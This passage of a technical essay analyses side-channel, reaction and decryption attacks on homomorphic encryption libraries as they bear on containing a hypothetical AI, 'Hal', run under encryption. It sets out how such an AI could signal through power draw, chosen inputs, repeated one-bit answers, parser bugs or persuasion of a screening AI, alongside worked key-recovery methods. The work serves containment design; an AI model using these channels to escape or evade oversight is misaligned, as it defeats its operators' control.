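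They also tried a defence, inserting random delays between the arithmetic operations so that an attacker wouldn't know where to look, but in the 2022 experiments the delays did not lower the success rate. To find the operations despite the delays, they cut each recording into windows of 1000 samples and trained a network to recognize the windows that contained part of a target operation. An addition lasts 2625 samples and a subtraction 3230, so each filled several windows in a row, and the network needed to recognize only one of them.

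Aydin and Aysu consider shuffling more promising. If the butterflies run in a random order, an attacker may still recognize the values but won't know which coefficient each belongs to. They left testing this to future work.

Masking is the usual defence against power analysis. It splits each secret value into random shares that add up to it, so no single intermediate value reveals the secret. It works best against attackers who combine many recordings, and less well when one recording shows all the shares. *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) describes an attack on a routine that samples polynomials with a fixed number of nonzero coefficients and uses tenth-order masking (eleven shares). The attack succeeds with one recording and is unsupervised, so it doesn't need a training set with known secrets. The routine comes from post-quantum cryptography, but some homomorphic schemes also use secret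 keys with a fixed number of nonzero coefficients.

### What a leaked key opens

Decryption requires only the ciphertext and the secret key s, regardless of when the ciphertext was created. Microsoft's *Security* note for SEAL-Embedded, a version of the library for small devices, warns that a leaked secret key puts at risk all earlier data encrypted under it or under a matching public key. Any data later encrypted with that public key is also at risk. Switching to a new key protects new ciphertexts but not those that somebody has already copied.

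This makes key generation the most valuable time to eavesdrop on a box, because a recording made weeks before the run can let an eavesdropper decrypt everything the evaluator later radiates. Splitting key generation across several machines, so that none of them ever holds the secret key s, would remove this single target.

SEAL can compress a secret key when saving it, but Microsoft notes that the compression rate can, at least in theory, reveal information about the key. An operator who lets outsiders see the sizes of backup files should therefore save the key uncompressed.

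### Turning a program into polynomials

Before encrypting Hal, the operators translate its code into the form that the interpreter expects, pad it to the standard length and cut it into blocks. An encoder then turns each block into a polynomial. In BFV, which computes on whole numbers, each coefficient can hold a small piece of the data, say 16 bits. SEAL also has a batch encoder for BFV that applies an inverse NTT to the block so that the evaluator can later add or multiply all its numbers at once. The CKKS encoder applies a related transform to real numbers, scales up the results and rounds them.

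Unlike encryption, these steps use no randomness, so the same block produces the same intermediate values every time. If the operators encrypt Hal again under a new key, perhaps after a failed run, a listener who recorded both sessions can average the two recordings of the encoder. Averaging might make the block readable even if a single recording is too noisy.

With 16 bits in each of 4096 coefficients, a polynomial holds 8192 bytes. A neural network with a trillion one-byte weights would fill about 120 million polynomials, each encrypted separately. Aikata, Krieger and Sinha Roy (2026) write in *Privacy at your Fingertips* that slow encryption and much larger ciphertexts are problems of all FHE schemes. A long encryption job gives a listener more time, but stealing Hal this way is laborious because each leaking encryption reveals only 8192 bytes.

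### Why the errors protect the message

To encrypt a message m with the public key, BFV draws a random polynomial u with small coefficients and two error polynomials, e₁ and e₂. The ciphertext is the pair

c₀ = Δm + p₀·u + e₁, c₁ = p₁·u + e₂ (mod q).

An outsider knows p₀, p₁, c₀ and c₁. Each polynomial has n coefficients, so without the errors, c₀ and c₁ would give 2n linear equations in the 2n unknown coefficients of u and m, which anyone could solve. The errors add another 2n unknowns, and the scheme's security depends on them.

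Suppose a side channel reveals e₂. The second equation now has only u left in it, so

u = (c₁ − e₂)/p₁ (mod q).

Putting this into the first equation gives

c₀ − p₀·u = Δm + e₁ (mod q).

Because e₁ is small compared with Δ, rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ removes it, just as in normal decryption. Dividing by Δ then gives the message, so recovering it doesn't also require knowing e₁.

This toy example uses single numbers in place of polynomials. Let q = 97, Δ = 24, p₀ = 56 and p₁ = 40. The encrypting machine chooses m = 3, u = 1, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 2, and publishes c₀ = 72 + 56 − 1 = 127, which is 30 modulo 97, and c₁ = 40 + 2 = 42. A listener who picked up e₂ computes u = (42 − 2)/40 = 1 and then c₀ − p₀u = 30 − 56 = −26, which is 71 modulo 97. The nearest multiple of 24 is 72, so the message is 72/24 = 3.

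The listener never learned the secret key, s. Each encryption uses new values of u, e₁ and e₂, so the leak exposes only one message. If the same leak occurred while the generator was drawing the error in the public key, it would reveal s.

### RevEAL

In *RevEAL* (2022), Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues attacked the routine that draws these errors. They ran SEAL 3.2 with n = 1024, the smallest setting, on a small 1.5 MHz RISC-V processor implemented on an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits). They describe it as the first side-channel attack on homomorphic encryption.

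SEAL 3.2 draws each error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.2 and rounds it to a whole number. It then uses a separate branch of code for each of three cases. It stores a positive number unchanged, subtracts the absolute value of a negative number from the modulus, and stores 0 as 0. The branches execute different instructions and leave visibly different patterns in the power draw, and the attack identified the sign (or a zero) correctly every time.

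Finding the exact value was harder. The attackers recorded 220,000 runs with known errors, built a statistical template for each value, and compared another 25,000 recordings with the templates. They recognized −1 in 95.7% of cases and −2 in 92.5%, but 1 in only 31.8% and 2 in 27.7%. Negative numbers are more exposed because the code processes them twice, before and after it flips the sign. For example, −2 and −3 contain the same number of 1s in the processor's binary format, but 2 and 3 do not, so the attackers can tell them apart after the code flips the sign.

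Aydin and colleagues estimated the remaining work by feeding the leaked values into software that calculates how far such hints simplify a lattice problem. The estimate fell from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2^4.4, or roughly 20. The signs alone would have left about 2⁸⁴ steps, which is still infeasible. The paper's own conversion rate gives 2^4.1, a negligible difference.

There is more reason to doubt the probabilities behind the estimate. The paper's examples treat errors of 1 and 2 as practically certain once measured, although the separate test got them right less than a third of the time. According to the paper, the two ways of scoring should differ only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The 2^4.4 is also an estimate of the remaining work, and the paper does not demonstrate recovering a message. The signs were completely reliable, so the effort for a typical recording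 probably lies between 2^4.4 and 2^84, which is far below the security the parameters are meant to provide.

### What newer versions changed

In SEAL 3.6, Microsoft changed the default distribution for drawing errors to a centered binomial. Sampling from it can be done by counting the 1s in two random strings of bits and subtracting one count from the other, which takes the same time whatever the result and avoids the three branches. The old bell curve remains available as an option, which the builder of a box should leave off. A later release added a setting that removes branches from critical functions even if someone has tampered with the compiler's options.

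Code that runs in constant time can still vary in its power draw. The new sampler still has to write its result to memory, and Aydin and colleagues left open whether version 3.6 has a different weakness. The concern is reasonable because Aydin and Aysu could read the key from the power draw of SEAL's NTT in version 4.1, even though its butterflies take constant time, which defeats an earlier timing attack by Drucker and Pelleg.

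Microsoft doesn't appear to have dealt with that leak. The notes in its *Releases* for the spring 2026 versions cover build problems, documentation and stricter checks on files from outside. *Release 4.4.4*, from later in 2026, mostly fixes encoding errors and missing input checks. Neither lists a countermeasure against power analysis of key generation, so someone who builds a box with SEAL should assume that the machine making the keys still leaks.

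### A faster way to encrypt, and its price

Hybrid homomorphic encryption spares the owner much of the work of encrypting a large program. The owner encrypts the program with a fast conventional cipher and sends the cipher's key once, under homomorphic encryption. The evaluator then runs the cipher's decryption homomorphically, which turns the program into ordinary homomorphic ciphertexts without revealing it.

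The drawback is that the encrypting machine reuses one key. Aikata, Czuprynko and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Securing Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Against Power Analysis*, recovered the complete key of HERA, a cipher designed for this purpose, from about 40 recordings of a microcontroller's power use. HERA multiplies each of the 16 numbers in its key by constants that anyone can calculate from public values. The researchers tried all 65,537 possible values of one number. For each value, they predicted how many 1 bits the result would contain in every recording, then chose the value whose predictions best matched the measured power. They repeated this for the other 15 numbers and confirmed the success rate on 100 random keys.

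A block of HERA with these settings carries about 32 bytes. A listener beside the encrypting machine would have 40 recordings after about 1,280 bytes of Hal's code, and could use the key recovered from them to decrypt the rest. Masking is a much better defence because the attack depends on combining recordings. Aikata and colleagues built a masked version of HERA that splits the key and all intermediate values into two random shares, and a standard statistical test for leakage supported the design.

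The same method may also work against ordinary key generation. When the generator makes the evaluation key, it multiplies one fixed secret by many public polynomials, much as HERA multiplies its key by known constants. Neither group tested this. If it works, an attacker would get enough repetitions from a single key generation, where the attack normally needs many separate recordings.

### How far the measurements carry over

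All these experiments used small, slow processors, with the probe attached to the device. At 12 MHz, the oscilloscope took about 83 samples per clock tick. The same oscilloscope would take one sample every three ticks on a 3 GHz server processor, which also runs many operations at once and produces more noise. Aydin and Aysu expect a faster clock to require more recordings for training, and Aydin and colleagues expect to need better equipment.

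The need for profiling also limits the attack. Aydin and colleagues trained and tested on a single device, and they say that attacking a different unit of the same model might need a more complicated method. The attacker also has to know the software version and parameters. These are probably public or easy to guess for a box, but the machine itself need not be accessible to anyone before it makes the key.

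The experiments show that information about the key is present in a single run and survives compiler optimization and random delays. They don't show that anyone could read a key from a server through a wall. A program on the same processor can sometimes learn secrets without a probe, by timing the processor's cache. The operator of a box has a considerable advantage over the maker of a consumer device because key generation is short and the operator chooses when and where it happens.

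### A program that is not running

While a machine encrypts Hal, Hal is only a file, so it can't notice a listener, choose when to signal or respond to anything. A leak at this stage can give a thief Hal's code, but Hal can't act through it.

The file could still contain a message if an AI helped to write it. The machine would draw slightly more power for blocks with many 1s than for blocks with few, and an earlier version of Hal could have arranged the blocks in a pattern. Hal would have had to compose this message in advance. The operators could prevent it by splitting each number in the file into two random shares, as in masking, and encrypting the shares on separate machines. The evaluator then adds the ciphertexts to get an encryption of the original number. Each encrypting machine would handle only random numbers, although the machine that does the splitting would still see the code.

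Christiano's scenario suits this argument well because someone hands over the design of an AI that apparently nobody has run. Developers train current AI systems by running a neural network on an enormous number of examples and adjusting it after each batch, and then they test it. If they train and test it without encryption, the AI will have spent months on ordinary hardware, where it could have influenced the machines' emissions, and encrypting it afterwards can't undo any signal already sent.

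Training or testing the AI on the box's own machines may leave unencrypted copies of it on their disks or in memory, in which case the evaluator would no longer hold only ciphertext. A capable AI might also alter the software on a machine where it runs. If that machine later makes the keys, a small change to its random-number generator could make the secret key predictable to anyone who knows about the change, with no need for an antenna. The keys should therefore come from a machine on which the AI has never run unencrypted.

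In principle the operators could train the AI under encryption from the start. Aikata and colleagues put the typical overhead of FHE at 10,000 to 100,000 times ordinary computation. Even at the lower figure, a three-month training run would take 2,500 years. In Christiano's scheme, however, the improved AI is already a ciphertext when Hal writes it, so the evaluator can run it without any machine encrypting it first.

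Inputs that the operators encrypt during the run differ because Hal may have influenced them. Suppose Hal can ask for one of two documents, and the operators decrypt the request and encrypt the document it names. The encrypting machine's power draw then depends on Hal's choice, and a listener who can tell from the power draw which document was encrypted receives one bit. With many requests, Hal could send a long message through a machine that never runs Hal's code.

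This channel exists only if the operators decrypt some of Hal's output before choosing a later input. If they decrypt nothing, their inputs can't depend on what Hal does, and they can choose and encrypt all of them before the run begins. They can't do this in a conversation with Hal, because each of their replies depends on Hal's last decrypted output.

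## Decrypting the output and acting on it

Decryption is the most exposed step in running Hal. The operators must eventually decrypt something for the run to be useful, and when they do, they use the secret key on a ciphertext whose message Hal chose. The result is the first plaintext that Hal has shaped during the run. Key generation, by contrast, ends before Hal starts, and with public-key encryption the machine that encrypts Hal never holds the secret key. The decryptor uses the key after Hal has had time to plan, perhaps many times, and people or programs then act on the result.

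Hal chooses the message but not its ciphertext. Several of the attacks below require someone who can choose ciphertexts, such as a person who has altered the evaluator's software or can replace data on its way to the decryptor. The emissions argument applies even if anyone can watch the evaluator, but it doesn't cover cases where someone controls what the evaluator sends for decryption.

### Where the key meets the ciphertext

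To decrypt a BFV ciphertext (c₀, c₁), the decryptor computes

c₀ + c₁·s = Δm + error (mod q)

and rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of Δ. To multiply quickly, it applies the NTT to c₁, multiplies the result point by point with the transformed key, and applies the inverse NTT to the products. The multiplications expose the key, because a listener who recorded the evaluator knows the other factor. The rounding exposes the message and its error, as in the earlier example with 31, 32 and 33.

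ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, has the same weak point. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) notes that in each of these products one factor comes from the secret key and the other from the ciphertext, and that the instructions are short and easy to locate in a recording. An attacker who records enough decryptions can attack the transformed key one number at a time, as Aikata and colleagues did with HERA. A homomorphic key takes more work, since each number usually has far more possible values than HERA's 65,537. But the attacker needs the key modulo only one of the primes that make up q, because the key's coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.

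The number of recordings available depends on how much the operators decrypt. A polynomial holds 8192 bytes, so a one-megabyte answer takes about 120 decryptions under the same key.

### Reading a single decryption

Masking makes it much harder to combine recordings, since the shares change each time. In 2017 Primas, Pessl and Mangard showed that an attacker may not need to combine any. Their single-trace attack, which works from one recording, targeted a small lattice scheme with n = 256 and q = 7681 on a microcontroller, and read the inverse NTT in three steps:

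1. They compared the radiation from each multiplication with templates recorded beforehand. The time that a division took revealed roughly how large the number was, and the shape of the signal narrowed it further, from 7681 possible values to the equivalent of about 130.
2. They combined these clues across the 1024 butterflies with belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities back and forth between connected quantities. Suppose the recording leaves 3 or 5 for one input of an addition, 1 or 2 for the other, and 5 or 9 for the sum. Only 3 + 2 = 5 fits, so the attacker knows all three numbers and can use them in the next butterfly.
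3. This gave them 192 intermediate values, each of which is a linear equation in the 256 key coefficients. A standard lattice method found the rest from the public key in about 45 seconds.

The attack recovered the key every time from real measurements. However, the researchers recorded the arithmetic operations separately and assembled each test decryption from those recordings, which makes the attack easier than it would be with one continuous recording. They tested masking in simulation. With masking, the attacker has to read both shares correctly, so a success rate of 90% falls to about 81%.

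The first attack relied on code whose running time varied and on close to a million templates, as Pessl and Primas (2019) acknowledged in *More Practical Single-Trace Attacks on the Number Theoretic Transform*. Their improved version needed 213 templates and worked on constant-time code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. But it targeted encryption, so it recovered the secret sent in one message and not the long-term key.

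Hamburg, Hermelink and colleagues (2021), in *Chosen Ciphertext k-Trace Attacks on Masked CCA2 Secure Kyber*, targeted the long-term key. They crafted ciphertexts that make most inputs to the inverse NTT zero, whatever the key is, which leaves fewer unknowns. Two to four side-channel recordings, depending on the version of Kyber, were enough to recover the key from a masked implementation. In their noise model, the attack tolerated more than twice as much noise as earlier attacks on masked code. Someone who controls the evaluator's output could therefore make a decryptor's key easier to recover from such recordings.

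Shuffling the order of the butterflies looks like the best defence so far. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) reports that nobody has published a single-trace key recovery from a shuffled NTT. However, the hardware design it examines chooses among only 64 orders per layer, so an operator should ask how much shuffling a product does.

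Large homomorphic parameters probably also make an attack harder. Belief propagation stores a probability for each possible value of each number, which is easy for 7681 values but impractical for billions, so an attacker would need a cruder method.

### Finding the error by provoking a retry

An attacker can mount a reaction attack without an antenna, by altering a ciphertext, sending it for decryption and watching whether the key holder complains. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated this on TFHE and the related scheme FHEW in *A Practical Full Key Recovery Attack on TFHE and FHEW* (2022).

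The earlier toy ciphertext shows how it works. With q = 64, Δ = 32, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (17, 40, 9), an encryption of 1 with error 2 has b = 60, and the decryptor computes 34. Values from 16 to 47 round to message 1, and all others round to 0. A malicious server adds a number to b, which adds the same number to the decryptor's value. It then halves the range of possible errors with each reply:

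| Added to b | Decryptor's value | Message | Client's reaction | Errors still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 0 | Asks for a retry | 0 to 15 |
| 8 | 42 | 1 | Accepts | 0 to 7 |
| 12 | 46 | 1 | Accepts | 0 to 3 |
| 14 | 48 | 0 | Asks for a retry | 2 or 3 |
| 13 | 47 | 1 | Accepts | 2 |

The server now knows the error. If it also knows that the message is 1, it can subtract both from b to get an exact linear equation in the key. With enough of these equations, it can solve for the key by Gaussian elimination.

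The server can find the message in a similar way. TFHE encodes 1 as a positive number μ and 0 as −μ, and the decryptor checks only the sign. Subtracting 2μ makes a 1 decrypt to 0, but a 0 still decrypts to 0, so a complaint means the message was 1.

The client has to be able to notice a wrong result without knowing the right one. In *vr2FHE*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of an encrypted database. The server returns some rows and an encrypted count of them, and the client repeats the query if the count doesn't match. The server only has to tamper with the count. A client that pays only for correct results has a strong incentive to ask for a free retry after a wrong one.

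In the 2022 experiments, recovering a 630-bit TFHE key took 19,838 client queries, or 29,200 when the server also used bootstrapping. Recovering a 500-entry FHEW key took 7,565. Each error took about 23 queries in TFHE and 8 in FHEW. Chaturvedi and colleagues also reported saving queries by timing the server's homomorphic operations. This saving is hard to reconcile with semantic security, because those operations use only public material, but the attack doesn't depend on the timing. The version in *vr2FHE* starts from the full range of errors and takes about 22,500 queries for TFHE and 5,200 for FHEW.

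A second attack in *vr2FHE* recovers the key directly by changing an entry of a instead of b. If the server lowers the first entry from 17 to 1, the decryptor's value rises from 34 to 50 and the message flips, so the first key entry isn't 0. If it lowers the second entry from 40 to 24, the value stays the same, because the key has a 0 there. This is the hardware fault described earlier, except the attacker chooses where it occurs. The sign of the error can hide the effect, so the server repeats each test on several ciphertexts. The attack needed about 4,600 queries for TFHE, and only about 310 of them produced a complaint.

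Several thousand queries would hardly stand out at a bank that handles 100,000 a minute. At ten altered ciphertexts a minute, an attacker would recover the key in less than eight hours. If the machine decrypted only one ciphertext a day, the attack would take more than twelve years, and the operators would see hundreds of failures in that time.

### A range check that reveals the key

CKKS decrypts to approximate numbers, which makes it harder to find an exact error threshold. The attack in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* avoids searching for the error at all. It starts from the public key, a pair (a, b) with b = a·s + e. The server subtracts Δ from a, and decrypting the new pair would give

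b − (a − Δ)·s = Δs + e.

Anyone can turn the public key into an encryption of the secret key. This is harmless as long as nobody decrypts it and acts on the result.

The server then uses the public rotation keys, which CKKS needs for bootstrapping, to move each coefficient of s into its own slot (a ciphertext holds one number per slot). It multiplies one slot by 4 and the others by 0. Suppose the client accepts a result only if every number is between −1 and 1. A coefficient of 0 gives a result near 0, which the client accepts, while 1 or −1 gives 4 or −4, which it rejects. For each nonzero coefficient, the server sends a second query that also subtracts 4 from the product. The client then accepts the result if the coefficient is 1, which gives 0, and rejects it if the coefficient is −1, which gives −8.

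The attack recovered the whole key in every test against Lattigo, an open-source library:

| Ring degree n | Nonzero key coefficients | Average queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | About two thirds | 6,832 | 30 seconds |
| 16,384 | About two thirds | 27,313 | 8.4 minutes |
| 65,536 | About two thirds | 109,232 | 142 minutes |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,801 | About 25 minutes for the final lattice step |

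When the key has few nonzero coefficients, the server can test many slots at once and discard whole groups that pass. It works out the signs from the public key without further queries.

A reaction reveals at most one bit, and a key of the third kind in the table contains about 104,000 bits, so the attack uses only about 5% more reactions than the minimum. Allowing 100,000 reactions is still not necessarily safe, because once an attacker knows enough coefficients, lattice methods can find the rest, as they do in the last row.

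The attack works only if the client decrypts ciphertexts that the evaluator supplies and checks whether the decoded numbers are acceptable, and the outcome of that check affects something the evaluator can observe. The deployment must also publish suitable rotation keys. The evaluator adds a new encryption of zero to every query, so each one looks like an ordinary ciphertext. It can also add the test to an honest result that the client expects.

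The paper mainly recommends that the client respond identically whether or not the check passes. It also recommends limiting the number of reactions per key and watching for unusually many rejections. Adding noise to the result doesn't work well here. To hide a 4 in a check that allows at most 1, the noise would have to reach 3, and the client would then reject honest results too. Requiring a cryptographic proof that the server ran the agreed computation would work, but it takes a lot of computation.

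### Published answers that contain the key

An attacker may not even need a malformed ciphertext. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that honest CKKS results can reveal the key to anyone who has both the ciphertext and the decrypted number. CKKS treats the encryption error as part of the rounding error in its approximate answer and doesn't remove it. The decryptor therefore releases v = b − a·s, and anyone who has (a, b) can compute

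b − v = a·s.

In the toy example, publishing 34 instead of the rounded message 1 lets an attacker compute 60 − 34 = 26, which is enough to identify the key. With polynomials, an attacker can usually recover the whole key from one ciphertext and its full-precision result by dividing by *a*. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from most of the main CKKS libraries.

A hospital that doesn't share its results is safe from this attack. A box is more exposed because, under the emissions argument, anyone with an antenna can obtain the evaluator's ciphertexts. If the operators publish Hal's answer as raw CKKS numbers, a listener can combine those numbers with the ciphertexts to recover the key and decrypt Hal.

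The standard remedy is for the decryptor to add fresh noise f to the result before releasing it. An observer then gets b − v = a·s − f, which is another LWE equation with an unknown error. The noise must be much larger than the error it hides, for the same reason as in joint decryption. Limiting an observer's advantage to about one in a billion per number requires noise roughly a billion times larger than the error, which removes about nine decimal digits of precision.

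Exact schemes such as BFV and TFHE seemed immune because rounding removes the error. Li and Micciancio had defined a stronger guessing game, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees decryptions of honestly produced ciphertexts. According to *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a paper from the FHE software company Zama, security under this game is equivalent to ordinary semantic security if decryption never fails. In most practical schemes, decryption occasionally fails, and an attacker can make failures more likely by doing permitted arithmetic.

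Suppose an encryption of 0 has error 2, again with Δ = 32. Adding copies together keeps the message at 0 but increases the error. Seven copies have error 14 and decrypt correctly, while eight have error 16 and decrypt to 1, which reveals that the original error was 2. *On the practical CPAD security of FHE* describes an attack that uses only requests the stronger game allows. The attack measures the size of errors, tests whether two errors have the same sign and then solves for the key. The attack recovered keys from BFV or BGV, a close relative, in the SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo libraries within a few minutes to a little over an hour, and from TFHE's library much faster.

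The operators of a box can choose parameters that make failure extremely unlikely for their computation. They then have to refuse to decrypt the result of any other computation, because the attacker's additions are legitimate operations.

### Why the encryption can't prevent this

Semantic security guarantees nothing to a key holder who shares decryption results. In the guessing game that defines it, the attacker may request encryptions but never sees a decryption or a reaction to one. Adaptive chosen-ciphertext security uses a stronger game that covers this situation. The attacker may have any ciphertext except the challenge decrypted, before or after receiving the challenge.

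No homomorphic scheme can be secure in this game. The attacker takes the challenge c, adds an encryption of 0 with the same operation the evaluator uses, and asks for the decryption of the sum. The rules allow this request because the sum is a different ciphertext, but it decrypts to the same message as c, so the attacker wins.

Ordinary lattice encryption avoids the problem by rejecting altered ciphertexts. The scheme in *Practical CCA2-Secure and Masked Ring-LWE* uses the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, in which the sender derives the encryption randomness from the message. The decryptor re-encrypts the recovered message and rejects the ciphertext unless the result is identical to it, a check that an evaluator's output would always fail.

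A weaker security game lets the attacker request decryptions only before the challenge. Homomorphic schemes can in principle be secure in this game, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that most existing ones, including TFHE and FHEW, are not. Their bootstrapping keys contain encryptions of the secret key, which the attacker can ask to have decrypted. Security in this game also doesn't by itself prevent reaction attacks.

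Someone who controls the evaluator could attack the box simply by sending part of the bootstrapping key, which contains the secret key in encrypted form, in place of Hal's output. The operators would then decrypt part of their own secret key and mistake it for Hal's answer. The attacker could also copy the encrypted key into Hal's encrypted memory. This would give Hal the key, which it could not find on its own, and Hal could hide it in an innocent-looking answer.

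The operators therefore need evidence that a ciphertext came from the agreed computation before they decrypt it. Cryptographic proofs would provide this but require a lot of computation. A less demanding method may be to run the evaluation on two separately built machines and decrypt only if their outputs match bit for bit. Homomorphic evaluation usually involves no fresh randomness, so two uncompromised machines should produce identical outputs. To pass the check, an attacker would have to alter both in the same way.

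### Keeping reactions away from the evaluator

Much of the applied work on homomorphic encryption assumes a server that is curious but follows the protocol. *mmFHE*, a radar system, states this assumption explicitly and treats whatever the client decrypts as disclosed by definition. This leaves out the difficult part for a box, which is how the decryptor's behaviour might feed back to the ciphertext side.

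A retry request is the most obvious way for information about the decrypted output to reach the evaluator. Ghaleb and Buchanan list error responses among the signals that attackers exploit, alongside power, radiation and timing. An error message can reveal which check failed, and therefore something about the value that failed it. If the evaluator starts its next job when the decryptor reports that it is done, the starting time reveals how long the output took to process. A log server that collects records from both sides can carry the same information, even if no program was meant to read it there, and an operator who restarts the evaluator after seeing a strange answer can also pass information back.

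The safest arrangement is for the decryptor to accept one ciphertext of a fixed size at a fixed time and send nothing back. The evaluator follows a schedule that the operators wrote before the run, even if decryption fails. If the operators expect occasional failures, they can schedule two runs and perform both regardless of the first result. A one-way link between the two sides can physically enforce part of this, but it can't stop a person from relaying information about the result to the evaluator's side.

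If the operators need to react, they can first generate a new key and re-encrypt everything. Someone watching then learns about the old key, which still decrypts old recordings but nothing encrypted after the change. The operators also have to repeat key generation and the encryption of Hal, with the leaks those steps involve.

The operators can't follow a fixed schedule when they converse with Hal, because each reply depends on the last answer. They can still send a reply of the same length at the same time every day, padded or empty if necessary. The evaluator then receives another ciphertext and can't tell what kind of reply it contains, although Hal can. If the operators say that an answer arrived garbled, Hal learns that decryption failed. Whether decryption fails depends slightly on the key and the errors, so it is best to avoid such replies.

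### Programs that read what Hal wrote

After decryption, an ordinary program has to open the output. It might be a text editor, a parser that converts the output into structured data, or a checker that looks for malicious code. Hal has chosen every byte that this program reads. If the program has a bug that lets a specially constructed file take control of it, Hal's output can run as code on the plaintext side, and neither encryption nor shielding protects against this.

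If that computer also holds the secret key, the code can read the key and decrypt a copy of Hal. The decryptor should therefore only decrypt, round and write a fixed number of bytes to another machine that has no key and no network connection. The second machine should accept only a very simple format, such as plain text of a set length using a small alphabet, because a short parser is easier to check for bugs than one that handles documents or images. Compressed files are a poor choice because their contents determine how much memory and time the parser uses.

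An AI that screens Hal's answers reads them as language, so Hal may also be able to persuade it or slip instructions to it without exploiting any software bug. The same applies to a human reader, and the operators can't fix that weakness with a software patch.

Checking the answer under encryption avoids exposing the checker. The evaluator runs the test on Hal's encrypted answer y and gets an encrypted bit p, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. It then computes p·y under encryption, so the decryptor gets only zeros for a failed answer, and the rejected text is never decrypted. A bug in the test may still let a bad answer through, but it can't give Hal control of an unencrypted machine.

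### One bit or a long answer

Christiano's scheme first decrypts only the one-bit result of the friendliness test. Whatever Hal does, the operators see either a 0 or a 1 and can decide in advance what to do in each case. They don't need a parser, and the program that reads the bit can be small enough for people to check completely. The decryptor also uses the key only once, so a listener gets a single recording and can't use attacks that combine many recordings.

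A single bit can still be harmful if a wrong answer leads to a harmful action. If a 1 causes the operators to release an AI, Hal needs only to produce a 1, so safety depends on the quality of the test. Repeated runs also let Hal send more information. After 20 runs with one bit each, Hal has chosen among about a million possible sequences, assuming it can remember or predict its earlier answers.

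A long answer gives Hal far more freedom than a single bit. A thousand characters, at eight bits each, can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ forms, including arguments, computer code and hidden messages. In Christiano's scheme, the single bit protects the operators from Hal's own text. But if the test succeeds, they run the new AI and decrypt the message it produces, which the single bit does not protect them from.

Christiano's other suggestion, a question with one checkable answer, lies in between. Suppose the operators ask for the prime factors of a large number and release the answer only if the factors are prime and multiply to that number. Hal can only answer correctly or fail, so it controls just one bit, however many digits the factors have. This works only if the answer is unique. If 1024 answers would pass, Hal can send ten bits by choosing among them.

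Even prime factors can come in different orders, so the evaluator should sort them before anything is decrypted. Mathematical proofs are harder to standardize because Hal can choose the variable names, the order of steps and often the whole approach, and a proof checker accepts every valid version. If the operators only want to know whether the theorem is true, they can run the proof checker under encryption and decrypt its result instead of the proof.

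## Plaintext inside or beside the evaluator by design

The emissions argument requires an evaluator that holds only ciphertexts and public keys. Many systems described as homomorphic don't meet this condition, usually for speed. Some keep a neural network's weights (the numbers learned in training) unencrypted on the evaluating machine. Others decrypt intermediate results and re-encrypt them, either in a protected part of a processor or on the customer's computer.

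### Encrypted data, readable weights

The radar system *mmFHE* is of the first kind. Its cloud server applies unencrypted filters and an unencrypted neural network to encrypted readings. The designers replaced every step that branches on the data with fixed arithmetic, and they prove that the server performs the same operations whatever the radar senses. The system recognized 84.5% of gestures with encryption and 84.7% without.

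Multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight w is simple. The evaluator multiplies every entry of the ciphertext by w, and

w·b = (w·a)·s + Δ(w·m) + w·e (mod q),

which is a ciphertext of w·m. In the first toy example, with q = 64, Δ = 16 and s = (1, 0, 1), an encryption of 1 had a = (10, 33, 7) and b = 35. For w = 3 the evaluator gets (30, 35, 21) and 41. The key holder computes 41 − 51 = −10, which is 54 modulo 64. The nearest multiple of 16 is 48, so the message is 3. The error has grown from 2 to 6.

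The message stayed hidden throughout, but the evaluator held the weight, 3, in plaintext in a register, and its power draw during the multiplication depends on that weight. Anyone who intercepts the ciphertexts before and after the multiplication can find the weight without access to the register, because 35·w = 41 (mod 64) has only one solution, w = 3.

Larger networks are no safer. A neuron multiplies many encrypted inputs by its weights and adds up the results. With a 630-entry TFHE key, each ciphertext has 631 numbers, each of which gives an exact linear equation in the weights. The ciphertexts going into and out of one neuron are therefore usually enough to find several hundred weights.

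Running time can reveal weights too. A program can skip weights of zero because they add nothing to the sum, so a neuron with many zeros finishes early. SEAL has a faster routine for plaintext polynomials with a single nonzero coefficient, so its timing depends on the plaintext. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026), in *Meeting in the Middle*, propose training networks whose zeros come in blocks, so that the evaluator can skip whole operations. This is a sensible way to save time, but the pattern of skipped blocks would identify the model to anyone who can time the evaluator and has a copy of the model.

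A ciphertext's size can also reveal which computation the server performed. Multiplying ciphertexts of M and N polynomials gives one of M + N − 1 polynomials, which the evaluator can then shrink with the evaluation key. Microsoft (2016) noted in a manual for an early version of SEAL that shrinking after every multiplication prevents this leak.

With the weights included, the evaluator's emissions are

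emissions = L(c, ek, r, w).

The emissions reveal nothing about the network's input or its activations, the intermediate values it computes from the input. The weights are the same for every input, so the attacker in the guessing game can put them into the simulation, and the reduction works as before. But Hal and a harmless network have different weights, and the encryption does nothing to hide which one the machine is running.

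This is weaker than Christiano's guarantee but still has some value for containment. Hal's activations stay encrypted, so nothing Hal works out during the run can affect the emissions. The remaining dangers are that a listener copies the weights and runs Hal elsewhere, or that an AI which influenced the training put a pattern into the weights in advance. Plaintext weights also rule out the second half of Christiano's scheme, in which Hal writes an improved AI whose code exists only as ciphertext. An evaluator that needs readable weights couldn't run that AI unless somebody decrypted it first.

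### Encrypting the program as well

To make Hal indistinguishable from a harmless program, the operators have to encrypt the program itself and run it on a fixed public interpreter. *Virtual Secure Platform* (2020) does this with a complete five-stage pipelined processor that runs over TFHE.

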